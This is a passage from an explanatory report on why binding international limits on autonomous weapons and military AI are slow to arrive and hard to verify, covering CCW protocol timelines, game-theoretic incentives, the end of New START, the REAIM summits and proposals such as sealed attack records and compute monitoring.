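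These General Assembly votes do not oblige any state to change a weapon or accept a treaty. Under the UN Charter, the Assembly can only make recommendations to its members, except on the UN's internal business, such as its budget. Voting for a resolution does not count as consenting to a treaty, even if the vote is unanimous.

The totals also overstate support for a treaty. The 2025 resolution received 156 votes, but campaigners count only 98 states that want a binding instrument or would consider negotiating one, and a little over 70 had said they were ready to negotiate from the expert group's draft. The counts cover different groups of states and are not strictly comparable, but support falls as the commitment becomes more definite.

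The Assembly can go further and vote, by majority, to call a conference to negotiate a separate treaty, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. In 2024 its members chose not to do this for the time being, and kept formal work towards an instrument inside the CCW.

### The earliest date for a binding protocol

Suppose the experts finish on time, every party then agrees that the result should be binding, and the parties adopt a protocol on the last day of 2028. Twenty states would still have to give formal notice that they accept it. The protocol would enter into force six months after the twentieth notice, but only for the states that had accepted it.

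A protocol adopted at the end of 2028 could enter into force in the middle of 2029 if twenty governments accepted it on the day of adoption. But governments need time to translate the text, consult their armed forces and get approval from their parliaments. Protocol IV took about 33 months from adoption to entry into force, and Protocol V about 36. The table applies each interval to the same 2028 adoption date.

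| | Protocol IV | Protocol V |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | 13 October 1995 | 28 November 2003 |
| Entry into force | 30 July 1998 | 12 November 2006 |
| US acceptance | 21 January 2009 | 21 January 2009 |
| Entry into force of a new protocol at the same pace | October 2031 | December 2031 |
| US acceptance of a new protocol at the same pace | April 2042 | February 2034 |

If everything goes well in Geneva and governments ratify at the usual speed, a protocol could therefore take effect in about the last quarter of 2031 at the earliest. A large group of committed states could move faster, since only twenty need to ratify and 98 are sympathetic. But most of the risk comes before ratification begins, because a single objection in 2028 would prevent adoption. The five years of talks that the United States proposed would have lasted until late 2031, about when a protocol could otherwise take effect.

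Twenty states could bring the protocol into force even if none of them had a large navy. That would do little for a crisis between the United States and China, because neither would be bound until it accepted the protocol itself. In the United States, two thirds of the senators present must consent before the president can ratify, and the Senate has no deadline. It approved Protocols IV and V together in September 2008, almost thirteen years after the adoption of Protocol IV and almost five after that of Protocol V. A state that accepts a protocol after the first twenty is bound six months later. If the United States accepted the new protocol as slowly as it accepted Protocol V, it would be bound in August 2034.

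Two cases are too few for a forecast. The Senate could act faster on a treaty the president strongly wanted, but it has left others waiting for decades.

AI developers work on a much shorter cycle. By early December 2026 they had released newer versions of all three models in Payne's February war games. If they replace their models about every ten months, they will go through six generations in the five years between the Geneva decision and the end of 2031. Model generations are only a rough measure of military capability, since a navy may keep the same software in service for years, but they show how quickly test results go out of date. A rule written in 2027 around a particular model's abilities or faults would probably describe an obsolete model by the time it took effect. A rule about what commanders must be able to do, such as stop a weapon after launch, would stay relevant longer.

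### What a protocol would leave out

The new instrument is to come under international humanitarian law, which limits how armed forces fight. That law's targeting rules require forces to distinguish soldiers and military equipment from civilians, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions before an attack. Autonomous weapons raise difficult questions under each of these rules.

Preventing a war is a different problem, because an attack can comply with the law of targeting and still escalate a crisis. In RAND's war game, Japan and the United States sank a crewed Chinese submarine, and China responded with a full-scale missile attack. Once two states are fighting, a submarine is normally a lawful target. A weapon that identified the submarine correctly and harmed no civilians would have passed the main legal tests, but the escalation would have been the same. Earlier in the game, China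 had shot down uncrewed aircraft. This killed nobody, so it would have raised few humanitarian objections.

Many of the other dangers, such as the patrol vessel's steering fault, the mistaken radar program and the straying network agent, do not involve an autonomous weapon. A forged recording of a defence minister is not a weapon in the CCW's sense either. A protocol on lethal autonomous weapons would not cover any of these cases, even if it entered into force in 2031 and every nuclear power joined it.

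Some rules written to protect civilians could still make a crisis safer. The ICRC has long recommended limits on how long an autonomous weapon may operate, over what area and against what kinds of target. A loitering munition that must stay inside a zone its commander has chosen and shut down after thirty minutes is less likely to come across a rival's radar than one that can roam for hours. A protocol could also ban certain weapons outright, which would keep them out of a crisis between states that had accepted it.

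The CCW's members would have to agree on a wider mandate to cover the steering fault, the radar program or the network agent, and a single member's objection could block that change too.

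## Why the leading military powers avoid binding limits

Whatever the voting rule in Geneva, each government will consider how a limit would affect it in a confrontation with a rival that had kept the limit, and with one that had secretly broken it. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others decide, offers a simple way to compare the two cases.

### Why a limit is harder to keep than a phone line

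Suppose A and B, the rivals in the disputed strait, each decide whether their armed uncrewed vessels may fire without an officer's approval. Each cell shows A's result first and B's second, on a scale from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

| | B requires approval | B delegates to machines |
|---|---|---|
| **A requires approval** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A delegates to machines** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each side would most like to be the only one that delegates decisions to AI, because its vessels would react faster than the other's. The worst outcome for either is to hold back while the other delegates. Both would rather hold back together than both delegate, since delegation by both gives neither an advantage and causes more accidents.

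If B requires approval, A gets 4 by delegating and 3 by requiring approval. If B delegates, A gets 2 by delegating and 1 by requiring approval. A therefore does better by delegating whatever B does, and the same is true for B. This is a prisoner's dilemma: both delegate and get 2 each, though they would get 3 each if both required approval. A treaty could move them to 3, but each would then have a reason to cheat.

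Now suppose that A and B decide whether to staff an incident channel day and night. Here 3 is the best outcome.

| | B staffs the line | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A staffs the line** | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **A does not** | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |

If only one state staffs the hotline, it pays for officers who have nobody to call, so neither state will start without the other. Once both are staffing it, a state that leaves lowers its own payoff from 3 to 2. Secret cheating is also pointless, because the other side would notice at the first test call. The two governments therefore need an agreement to set up the hotline but very little enforcement to keep it running. This assumes that neither gains by not answering; a government that hoped to frighten its rival with silence would rank the outcomes differently.

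Rivals deal with each other repeatedly, so a limit on delegation has a better chance than it does in the first table. Here the table's numbers are yearly gains, and p is the probability that the relationship lasts another year. If A cheats, and B notices after a year and then delegates permanently, A gains 1 in the first year and loses 1 in every later year. A does at least as well by keeping to the limit if p is at least 1/2. If B takes k years to notice, pᵏ must be at least 1/2, so with a five-year delay p must be about 0.87 or higher.

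Limits therefore depend on detecting violations quickly and on both sides expecting to deal with each other for years to come. Detection is difficult because an outsider can rarely see how much a machine decides. Limits are weakest in a crisis, when they matter most, because a government that expects war within weeks has little reason to value the benefits of restraint in later years.

These numbers are invented, and the argument depends on how governments rank the outcomes. A government that expected its own machines to misfire might hold back from using them regardless of what its rival did. That ranking is more plausible for machines that launch nuclear weapons than for machines that fly drones.

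### What a crisis adds

Jamming gives militaries a practical reason to let drones operate autonomously. When the enemy jams a drone's radio signal, the pilot loses control, and the drone can turn back, circle, crash or carry on by itself. Both armies in Ukraine have faced this problem, and developers have responded with software that steers a drone over the last stretch to a target the pilot chose before losing contact. Some units instead use drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which keeps the pilot in control but limits the range.

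If a navy promised that an officer would approve every shot, a rival could stop its uncrewed vessels from firing by jamming their communications. Jamming kills nobody, so a government may well try it early in a crisis. An exception that let the vessels fire on their own after losing contact would remove human control just when a mistake was most dangerous.

Fear of being slower than an opponent also discourages binding limits. If a missile arrives ninety seconds after a radar detects it and approval to fire takes forty, the defenders have fifty seconds left to shoot it down. They cannot see how long the other side's approval takes, so they plan for the fastest opponent they can imagine. In 2019, the American writers Lowther and McGiffin applied this reasoning to nuclear weapons, arguing that hypersonic missiles and stealthy cruise missiles leave so little time to respond that the United States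 may need an automated system to guarantee retaliation (cited in Schwartz and Horowitz, *Out of the Loop*, 2025).

Supporters of human control usually cite Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer whose early-warning system reported an American missile attack in September 1983. Petrov judged that the computer was wrong and did not pass the warning on. A faster system without him would have been worse. But a government worried about losing a naval battle may give little weight to a false alarm that ended well.

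Governments also gain from keeping rivals unsure how much autonomy their weapons have. A rival's captains will stay further from a vessel that might fire on its own, and the government that owns the vessel can still blame the software if a shot goes wrong. To comply openly with a limit, that government would have to reveal which vessels need an officer's approval to fire. The rival would then know which ones it could approach safely or disable by jamming their communications.

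A government may even want its rival to know that no human can stop the machine. Thomas Schelling, an American economist who wrote about nuclear strategy, compared a nuclear crisis to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the car can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. A nuclear-armed rival may doubt a leader's threat to attack, because attacking would invite destruction in return. Programming a computer to launch regardless of the consequences could make the threat more believable.

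The Soviet Union built a nearly automatic system for nuclear retaliation, known as Dead Hand or Perimeter. Once officers had switched it on, it monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and had lost contact with the Soviet leadership, it passed launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker, who made the final decision. Moscow kept the system secret, so it could not serve as a threat, though it could still be used to retaliate.

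### The experiments on automated nuclear threats

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes nuclear threats more convincing. They asked British respondents to imagine that Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In the first version, Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces but does not mention nuclear weapons. Respondents estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO ignored the warning, and said whether Britain should still join in using missiles or aircraft.

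They then read a version with an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries. Some read that Putin kept control of the decision, while others read that an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft.

The researchers ran the experiment on 800 members of the public in September 2023 and on about 1,060 in February 2024. The second time, they removed a sentence stressing that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. In October 2024 they used the milder wording on 117 Members of Parliament, who read both explicit threats in random order.

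Explicit threats worked better than the vague warning in all three samples. In the first sample, the share of respondents who thought nuclear use was likely rose from 35% to 56%, and support for crossing Putin's red line fell from 54% to 45%. The evidence that automation added to the effect was less consistent.

| Automated threat compared with one Putin controls | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
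|---|---|---|---|
| Seemed more likely to be carried out | Yes, by 12.3 points | Yes | No significant difference |
| Made people less willing to cross the red line | Yes | No significant difference | Yes, by about 9 points |
| Seemed more likely to cause an accident | Yes, by over 13 points | Yes | No significant difference |

The MPs' answers are the most relevant to policy and the hardest to explain. On average, they put the chance of nuclear use at about 39% whether or not the explicit threat was automated, yet they were less willing to defy the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a machine was in charge, since nobody can bargain with a computer. MPs may also have thought it would be easier to explain to voters why Britain had backed down from an automated threat.

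A real leader would find the effect harder to exploit, because a rival without firm evidence might suspect a bluff. In every explicit version, British and American intelligence agencies confirmed that Putin had given the order, and in the automated version they also confirmed that the system was on. To use automation as a threat, a government would have to prove that the machine was in control. It would have to hide this if it wanted the benefits of ambiguity instead.

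Explicit threats also have drawbacks. In the first survey, they made respondents see Russia as more dangerous, raised support for a significant increase in defence spending and reduced support for nuclear disarmament. When both sides make credible threats, neither may give way. In Payne's simulated crises between language models, high credibility on both sides accelerated the conflict. The experiments therefore show why a government might be tempted to automate, but not that it would be wise to do so. The temptation is enough to make some governments want to keep the option.

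### What the leading powers' policies allow

American policy permits autonomous weapons and regulates how officials approve them. The Department of Defense last updated its main rule, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, in January 2023. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as quoted by First Amendment Watch. Senior officials must approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the armed forces field it. They must review it again if its algorithms, missions, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially.

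The directive gives the Pentagon considerable latitude in a crisis. According to Breaking Defense, the deputy secretary of defence can waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need", and a spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed it. In the NOTUS article *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, an official says that a human operator has always been "in the loop" under the directive. The directive's wording is looser than that, because an officer who sends a weapon into an area and lets it choose targets there might have exercised the "appropriate" judgment it calls for without approving any particular target.

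On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. His order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), calls for faster adoption of military AI and accuses competitors of using autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". A government that believes this about its rivals is in the right-hand column of the first table, where its only choices are 1 and 2.

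The memorandum also requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as being able to monitor and correct them as needed. Correction may come too late if a weapon has already fired. The Council on Foreign Relations noted in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that responsibility for AI use rests with the military chain of command, not with outside regulators.

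The US government has also resisted AI companies' attempts to restrict military use of their models beyond existing law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a new Pentagon policy that AI companies must accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon took coercive measures against the company in February and March 2026. The US is therefore unlikely to accept similar restrictions from a rival.

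The US military is reorganising around autonomous warfare. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*, 2026). Two months later, the project's leaders set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

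China appears more open to a ban, but its definition would exempt most weapons. In a 2022 working paper for the UN talks, it listed five characteristics of an unacceptable autonomous weapon: it is lethal, carries out its whole task without human intervention, cannot be stopped once it has started, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways that take its abilities beyond what people expected. On the usual reading, a weapon must have all five to be banned, so a designer could escape the ban by adding a way to call the weapon back. The law of war already forbids indiscriminate weapons, so China would give up almost nothing it could lawfully use.

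Russia's papers for the talks define autonomous weapons as fully autonomous uncrewed devices "other than ordnance" that operate without any operator involvement. Loitering munitions, which are among the most common weapons with some autonomy, might count as ordnance and so fall outside the definition.

India has called a binding instrument premature. In 2023 it joined Russia in voting against the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, while China and Israel abstained. Israel has argued that such weapons could strike more precisely and so spare civilians. It also makes the Harpy and other loitering munitions, which gives it a commercial reason to avoid limits. The United States has favoured mild international statements and voted for the 2023 resolution, but it voted against the resolution's successor in 2025.

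### The summit in A Coruña

In February 2026 the same powers also did not endorse "Pathways to Action", a non-binding document from the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits in 2023, and 85 states attended the third, held in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February. The document includes principles on international law, testing AI systems throughout their life cycle, and human responsibility.

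About a third of the participating countries agreed to the declaration on the final day, but the United States and China opted out, as Waldersee reported in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). The number had reached 40 by 26 February, according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from the Singapore research institute RSIS. By July, the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) listed 45 countries, including nuclear-armed Britain, France and Pakistan, but not the United States, China, Russia, India or Israel.

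The 2026 document had less support than the earlier ones and was the first that neither the United States nor China endorsed. Both were among the more than 50 countries that endorsed the 2023 document. The United States, but not China, was among the more than 60 that endorsed the 2024 document.

The decline had causes unrelated to weapons. Delegates told Waldersee that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. RSIS mentions worsening relations between Washington and Beijing, the dispute over Greenland and a delay that weakened the summit's momentum. The advantages of delegating to machines can explain why even the earlier summits produced only voluntary texts, but they were much the same in 2023, when both powers signed, so they cannot explain the decline on their own.

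### The end of New START

A treaty limit is also worth less if the other side is likely to withdraw. In 2002 the United States left the treaty limiting missile defences. In 2014 it publicly accused Russia of testing a missile forbidden by the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range forces, and in 2019 it left that treaty. In 2020 it left the Open Skies treaty, which allowed observation flights over members' territory, and Russia followed in 2021. In 2023 Russia left the treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe.

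New START was the last treaty limiting the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and provided for inspections, until Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, the day the A Coruña summit on military AI closed.

Putin offered to keep to New START's central limits while the United States and Russia worked out a new agreement. Trump turned the offer down, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio called for a "new era" of arms control that would include China, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). Two days after the treaty expired, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, discussed a reported handshake deal not to do anything drastic for six months while the two sides talked.

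Those six months passed without a new treaty. On 5 August the Russian newspaper Kommersant cited a source who said there was no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in new initiatives (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In late September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that talks should have begun "yesterday" because they would take a long time (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

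Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen on 19 November. They declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association calls this useful but "woefully insufficient". The three countries, with Britain and France, have held a formal nuclear dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on disarmament. As of the association's December article, there were still no negotiations.

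This history matters for AI because a limit on autonomous weapons would require each government to give up an advantage now in return for its rival's restraint later. American officials remember accusing Russia of cheating for five years before the United States left the 1987 treaty. Russian officials remember that Washington left the missile-defence treaty lawfully, by giving notice. Each experience lowers the chance that a bargain would last. Rubio's demand to include China also means that a Chinese refusal can block a deal between the other two.

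### Why Cold War rivals accepted limits

The United States and the Soviet Union limited weapons they valued even though both were tempted to cheat, so the temptation shown in the first table does not seem enough to explain why states avoid binding limits. In 1972 they restricted missile defences and froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. Under the 1987 treaty they destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles.

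Several conditions made those bargains easier. Satellites could count missile silos and submarines under construction, so the other side would probably have detected a large violation before it changed the balance. In the terms used above, k was small. Each side could also already destroy the other after absorbing a first strike, so an extra missile added little and the gap between 4 and 3 was narrow. Only two governments had to agree, and long-range missiles had no civilian market.

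Limits on autonomous systems are hard to verify because a software update can change what a vessel may do without altering anything a satellite could see. Nobody knows how much advantage more autonomy will bring, and a government that expects a large one will not trade it away early. Control is also difficult because many states make drones, and private companies develop much of the underlying AI for civilian customers.

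The Cold War also shows the risk of putting off limits on a technology because one side leads in it. The 1972 US-Soviet agreement limited launchers, which both sides could count and had enough of, but not the number of warheads on each missile. The United States was ahead in putting several independently aimed warheads on one missile and did not want to give up its lead. The Soviet Union deployed such missiles within a few years, and both sides ended up with far more warheads aimed at them.

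By that standard, keeping computers from launching nuclear weapons should be among the easiest AI limits to agree on, since only nine states have the weapons and few leaders want to hand over the decision. Schwartz and Horowitz note that China, France, Britain and the United States have made policy commitments to limit AI in nuclear command. Yet every nuclear-armed state opposed or abstained on a 2025 General Assembly resolution about the risks of combining AI and nuclear weapons, according to RSIS. The A Coruña document also omitted an expert commission's proposal for a binding agreement on human control over nuclear use. RSIS attributes the omission to the nuclear powers' refusal to accept any conditions on how they deploy their arsenals. They would still have that motive even if none of them planned to automate a launch.

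## Why compliance is hard to check

Nuclear treaties limited objects that the other side could count. Satellites could photograph missile silos, and under New START, inspectors visited bases and counted the warheads on a missile they had chosen. When weapons looked alike, a physical measurement could sometimes distinguish them. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* recounts how experts built a detector that told the two apart by their neutron emissions.

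Autonomy is hard to count or measure because it resides mainly in software. According to Lawfare, an American website on law and security, an autonomous weapon can look exactly like a remotely operated one, and a setting may be all that lets it kill without an operator. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, says the difference between a lethal and a non-lethal robot may be a few lines of code.

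Suppose state A promises that its armed patrol vessels will fire only with an officer's approval. State B's inspectors board one and find that the software does require approval. After they leave, A's technicians load a different version in a few minutes, then restore the old one before the next visit. B could still count the vessels, measure the range of their missiles and note where the vessels are based. Older treaties often restricted such features, but B would learn very little from them about who or what decides to fire.

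### Why states refuse inspections

A could reassure B by letting B's engineers examine the software on every vessel at any time. But those engineers would learn how the vessels recognise targets, and therefore how to fool them. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this trade-off between transparency and security is the main obstacle to limiting arms.

In their mathematical model, one state may arm in secret while another watches it. A deal requires enough monitoring to make cheating unattractive, which sets a minimum. But monitoring also reveals other things, and if the watching state learns too much, it will do better by attacking or building up its own forces than by keeping the deal, which sets a maximum. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no level of inspection satisfies both sides.

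In this model, fear of cheating alone does not prevent an agreement. If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, the two sides could make them as strict as necessary, and a deal would always be possible, however tempting the weapon. But real inspections usually reveal more. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) gives the example of a state that wants to prove it has not deployed a weapon at its military bases. It has to reveal where the bases are, which may make them targets in a later war.

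Some limits require less intrusive monitoring than others. Coe and Vaynman expect a cap of a hundred nuclear weapons to need less monitoring than a total ban, because cheating would change the balance of power less. By the same reasoning, B could check a cap on the number of A's armed uncrewed vessels more easily than a ban on letting the vessels choose targets.

### An illustration with invented numbers

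Let G be what a state gains by cheating, p the chance that the other side detects it, and L the penalty if it does. (In the previous section, p stood for the chance that a relationship would last another year.) The expected penalty is p times L, so the state complies if

G < pL

With G = 4 and L = 10, p must exceed 0.4. Suppose B's satellites and spies would catch A only one time in ten. The expected penalty is then 1, so A cheats. Inspections could raise p enough, but suppose they would expose secrets worth 6 to A, while the agreement is worth only 5 to it. A would be 1 worse off than with no agreement, so it refuses. Looser inspections would expose less, but A would still gain by cheating, so B would have no reason to trust them and the two can't reach a deal.

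If better-designed inspections reduced A's loss from exposed secrets to 3, A would gain 2 overall and could sign. Raising the penalty L to 20 would also help, because p would then only have to exceed 0.2, and A might accept the lighter inspections needed to reach that level.

But a penalty deters only if the cheater expects it to be imposed. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. If A expects a penalty of 5 instead of 10, p must exceed 0.8 to deter cheating. If A expects 4 or less, even certain detection will not deter it. An essay in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) therefore recommends agreeing on a set of penalties with clear triggers. These could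 range from the loss of access to advanced chips to trade embargoes and military threats.

### Iraq, Britain and the superpowers

Coe and Vaynman found the trade-off in three very different settings. One was Iraq, which had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed UN inspectors. Drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, Coe and Vaynman attribute this to Saddam Hussein's fear of being overthrown. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors needed to search them, but he also lived there. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also handled his personal security.

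His fear was reasonable, since the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and the United States was supporting attempts to remove him. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons. The lack of convincing inspections contributed to the 2003 invasion.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited their largest warships without inspections. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and spies could watch the yards. The same governments failed to limit aircraft and armies. Factories that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers, so France insisted on inspections. Britain feared that inspections would expose its lack of military stores, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". France relied on a British promise of help against Germany, and would have had reason to doubt that promise if inspectors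 had found the shortage.

The United States and the Soviet Union worked around the problem in the talks that led to the 1987 missile treaty. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere and at any time. Moscow refused, and American officials eventually concluded that they could not accept such inspections of their own sites either. The negotiators settled on narrower access, including a sensor at one production plant that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles.

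These rivalries account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. That figure measures the size of the arms races, not how much of the spending the trade-off caused. Archival records are stronger evidence, because they show officials explicitly weighing what inspectors would find out against what inspections would give away.

### Weapons that look civilian

Civilian use makes drones and software even harder to check. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) classifies 24 military technologies by how easily an observer can tell the military version from the civilian one, and by how widely armed forces and the economy use them. When the versions are hard to tell apart, inspectors have to look more closely, which exposes more secrets if the technology is widely used.

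| | Narrow use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles since 1970: few obstacles to agreement | Warships, artillery: agreements that rely on spying or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear material: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, spacecraft since 1970: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand corner the "dead zone". Nuclear plants fall outside it, even though the same equipment can make fuel for a power station or a bomb, because they usually stand apart from other military activity. An inspector who sees everything inside a plant therefore learns little about the country's tanks or aircraft.

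Compliance became harder to check as spacecraft became more capable. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for inspections, because American officials were confident that they could identify a Soviet orbital bomb. A decade later, the United States and the Soviet Union were developing craft that could approach a satellite to repair or disable it. When they discussed banning anti-satellite weapons, Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the Space Shuttle. The Americans considered the shuttle civilian but struggled to prove it. Three rounds of talks failed between 1978 and 1989. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the disclosures needed for verification could "create an unacceptable risk".

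Only five of the study's 29 cases fall in the dead zone, and Vaynman and Volpe classified the cases themselves. Governments that dislike a treaty for other reasons can also cite verification problems as an excuse. The anti-satellite case is more convincing than the case count because declassified documents show officials raising verification problems in private.

Vaynman's two studies also differ on why the superpowers could limit long-range missiles in 1972 after failing to freeze them in 1964. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe put more weight on changes in the rockets themselves, because military missiles went into hardened silos while space rockets grew larger and still flew from well-known launch sites. If better satellites were the main reason, better sensors might eventually help check compliance on AI too, although a camera can't detect a software setting.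 If the changes in the rockets mattered more, governments would have to build autonomous systems that others can recognise.

### Why AI is harder still

Colin Kahl, replying to Sisson, describes a "double-distinguishability problem". First, AI software with military uses, such as a tool for breaking into networks, is likely to be present on both civilian and military systems. Second, even among military drones or satellites, an observer can hardly tell which ones use AI. B may be certain that A's patrol vessel is a warship and still not know whether its software can open fire. As AI spreads through nearly all military and civilian systems, inspecting it will also expose more secrets.

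Vaynman and Volpe concluded in 2023 that these problems would defeat international controls on military AI. In a 2025 essay for the Perry World House collection, they still called the prospects dim, but suggested that leading states and companies could improve them by requiring military AI to use distinct hardware or safety procedures, so that others could recognise it. But the Pentagon wants to put commercial models to "any lawful use", which makes the military and civilian versions harder to separate.

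Some sceptics doubt that a treaty could define what to inspect. Kendall (2026), a former US Air Force secretary, sees no workable line between acceptable systems already in service and those a treaty would ban. In *Frank Kendall on the trouble with banning autonomous weapons*, he points out that a "defensive" air-defence system can shoot down an airliner. His objection is strongest against a general ban on autonomy. A narrower rule, such as one keeping uncrewed vessels out of a particular strait, would not need to define autonomy.

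### Sealed records of an attack

After a weapon fires, investigators could check whether a person had been in control, instead of inspecting the weapon beforehand. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, proposes secure records for armed uncrewed vehicles. ICRAC, a group of academics who support a ban, describes a similar scheme in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* Each state would keep its own records, and a treaty organisation would help authenticate them and link them to a particular weapon and time. The state would release a record only for an inquiry into a suspicious event, or perhaps for a few random checks.

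A cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file, could let investigators check whether a state has altered its record of an attack. When state A's vessel fires, its computer stores the sensor data and the operator's commands, computes the hash and sends only the hash to the treaty organisation. The hash reveals nothing useful about the vessel. If state B later demands an inquiry and A hands over the file, investigators compute the hash again, and it will not match the original if A has since changed even one character.

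This would reduce A's loss of secrets, the 6 in the illustration. But the hash proves only that nobody altered the file after the computer sealed it. If A had fed the recorder false commands from the start, the codes would still match. A could also refuse to cooperate, or use a vessel without a recorder. Even an accurate record would arrive too late to help in the first hours of a crisis, when B has to decide whether to shoot back.

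### When approval is only nominal

Sealed records would be most useful for a rule requiring a human decision. Kahl wants the United States and China to pledge that a human will authorise any use of weapons in routine peacetime encounters. In the same exchange, Sun Chenghao warns that governments have to be able to demonstrate human control, not just assert it.

Suppose an officer on A's command ship receives forty recommended targets in two minutes and approves them all. The log would contain forty authentic human approvals, averaging three seconds each. B might object that the officer approved the targets without reviewing them, although three seconds can be enough for an officer who has been watching the same target for an hour. If the treaty required at least ten seconds per approval, A could train its officers to wait ten seconds before pressing the button.

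Whether the officer really had a choice depends on what else was on the screen, how often officers reject the machine's advice, and what happens to those who do. A drill that included deliberately wrong recommendations would test this better than a log would. But A would be unlikely to let B watch, since every mistake would show B how to deceive A's crews.

Exceptions also make compliance hard to check. ICRAC (2018) would let a defensive system fire automatically when a human could not react in time, though never at people. The system would have to wait for a human decision until safety required an immediate response. ICRAC thinks inspectors could handle narrow, clearly defined exceptions, but it concedes that the limits are easy to break and that breaking them may bring a military advantage. After a real incident, the two governments might argue for months over whether an officer had had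 time to decide.

### Test procedures and computing hardware

Kahl also proposes that the two countries exchange their principles and documented processes for testing military AI, but not the code. B could learn, for example, whether A tests its navigation software under satellite jamming. This could correct wild assumptions about how careless the other side is, but B still could not verify whether A had followed the procedure or which version of the software it had installed.

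Detailed exchanges involve the same trade-off as inspections. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews a study of past cooperation on nuclear safety, which found that sharing complex safety technology required a great deal of trust because each side risked exposing sensitive information. If A handed over its test results, B would learn which kinds of jamming A's vessels handled badly.

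Computing hardware is easier to monitor because developers train the largest AI models on thousands of specialised chips, in data centres that draw a lot of power. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set size. Operators would keep tamper-evident records of their chip use, and a joint secretariat would compare the records with chip inventories and ask for access if something looked wrong.

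Such an agreement could give warning of a powerful new model, but it would reveal little about how a navy uses it. Knowing where the chips are does not show whether their owner is using them for civilian or military work. The Perry World House collection also describes checking the many smaller AI systems as infeasible, and the software that steers a patrol vessel or approves its shots could easily be among them. The threshold would also become less meaningful over time. Daley notes that developers are learning to get more from the same amount of computing, and that a model can gain new abilities by reasoning for longer after training.

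The records could also leak secrets. B could combine A's reported chip use with satellite images, hiring and power consumption to estimate when A's next model would be ready. AI would make such inferences easier, so improving the monitoring tools would also make them more useful for spying. Daley expects a vicious circle in which fear of spying leads a government to release less data, the gaps give critics in the other country a reason to demand more access, and those demands increase the fear of spying.

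Daley's main remedy is monitoring that reports only whether a state is complying and lets that state check what the monitors collected and kept. Researchers have shown how to reduce leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but nobody has shown that this would work against a hostile government.

### Rules about visible behaviour

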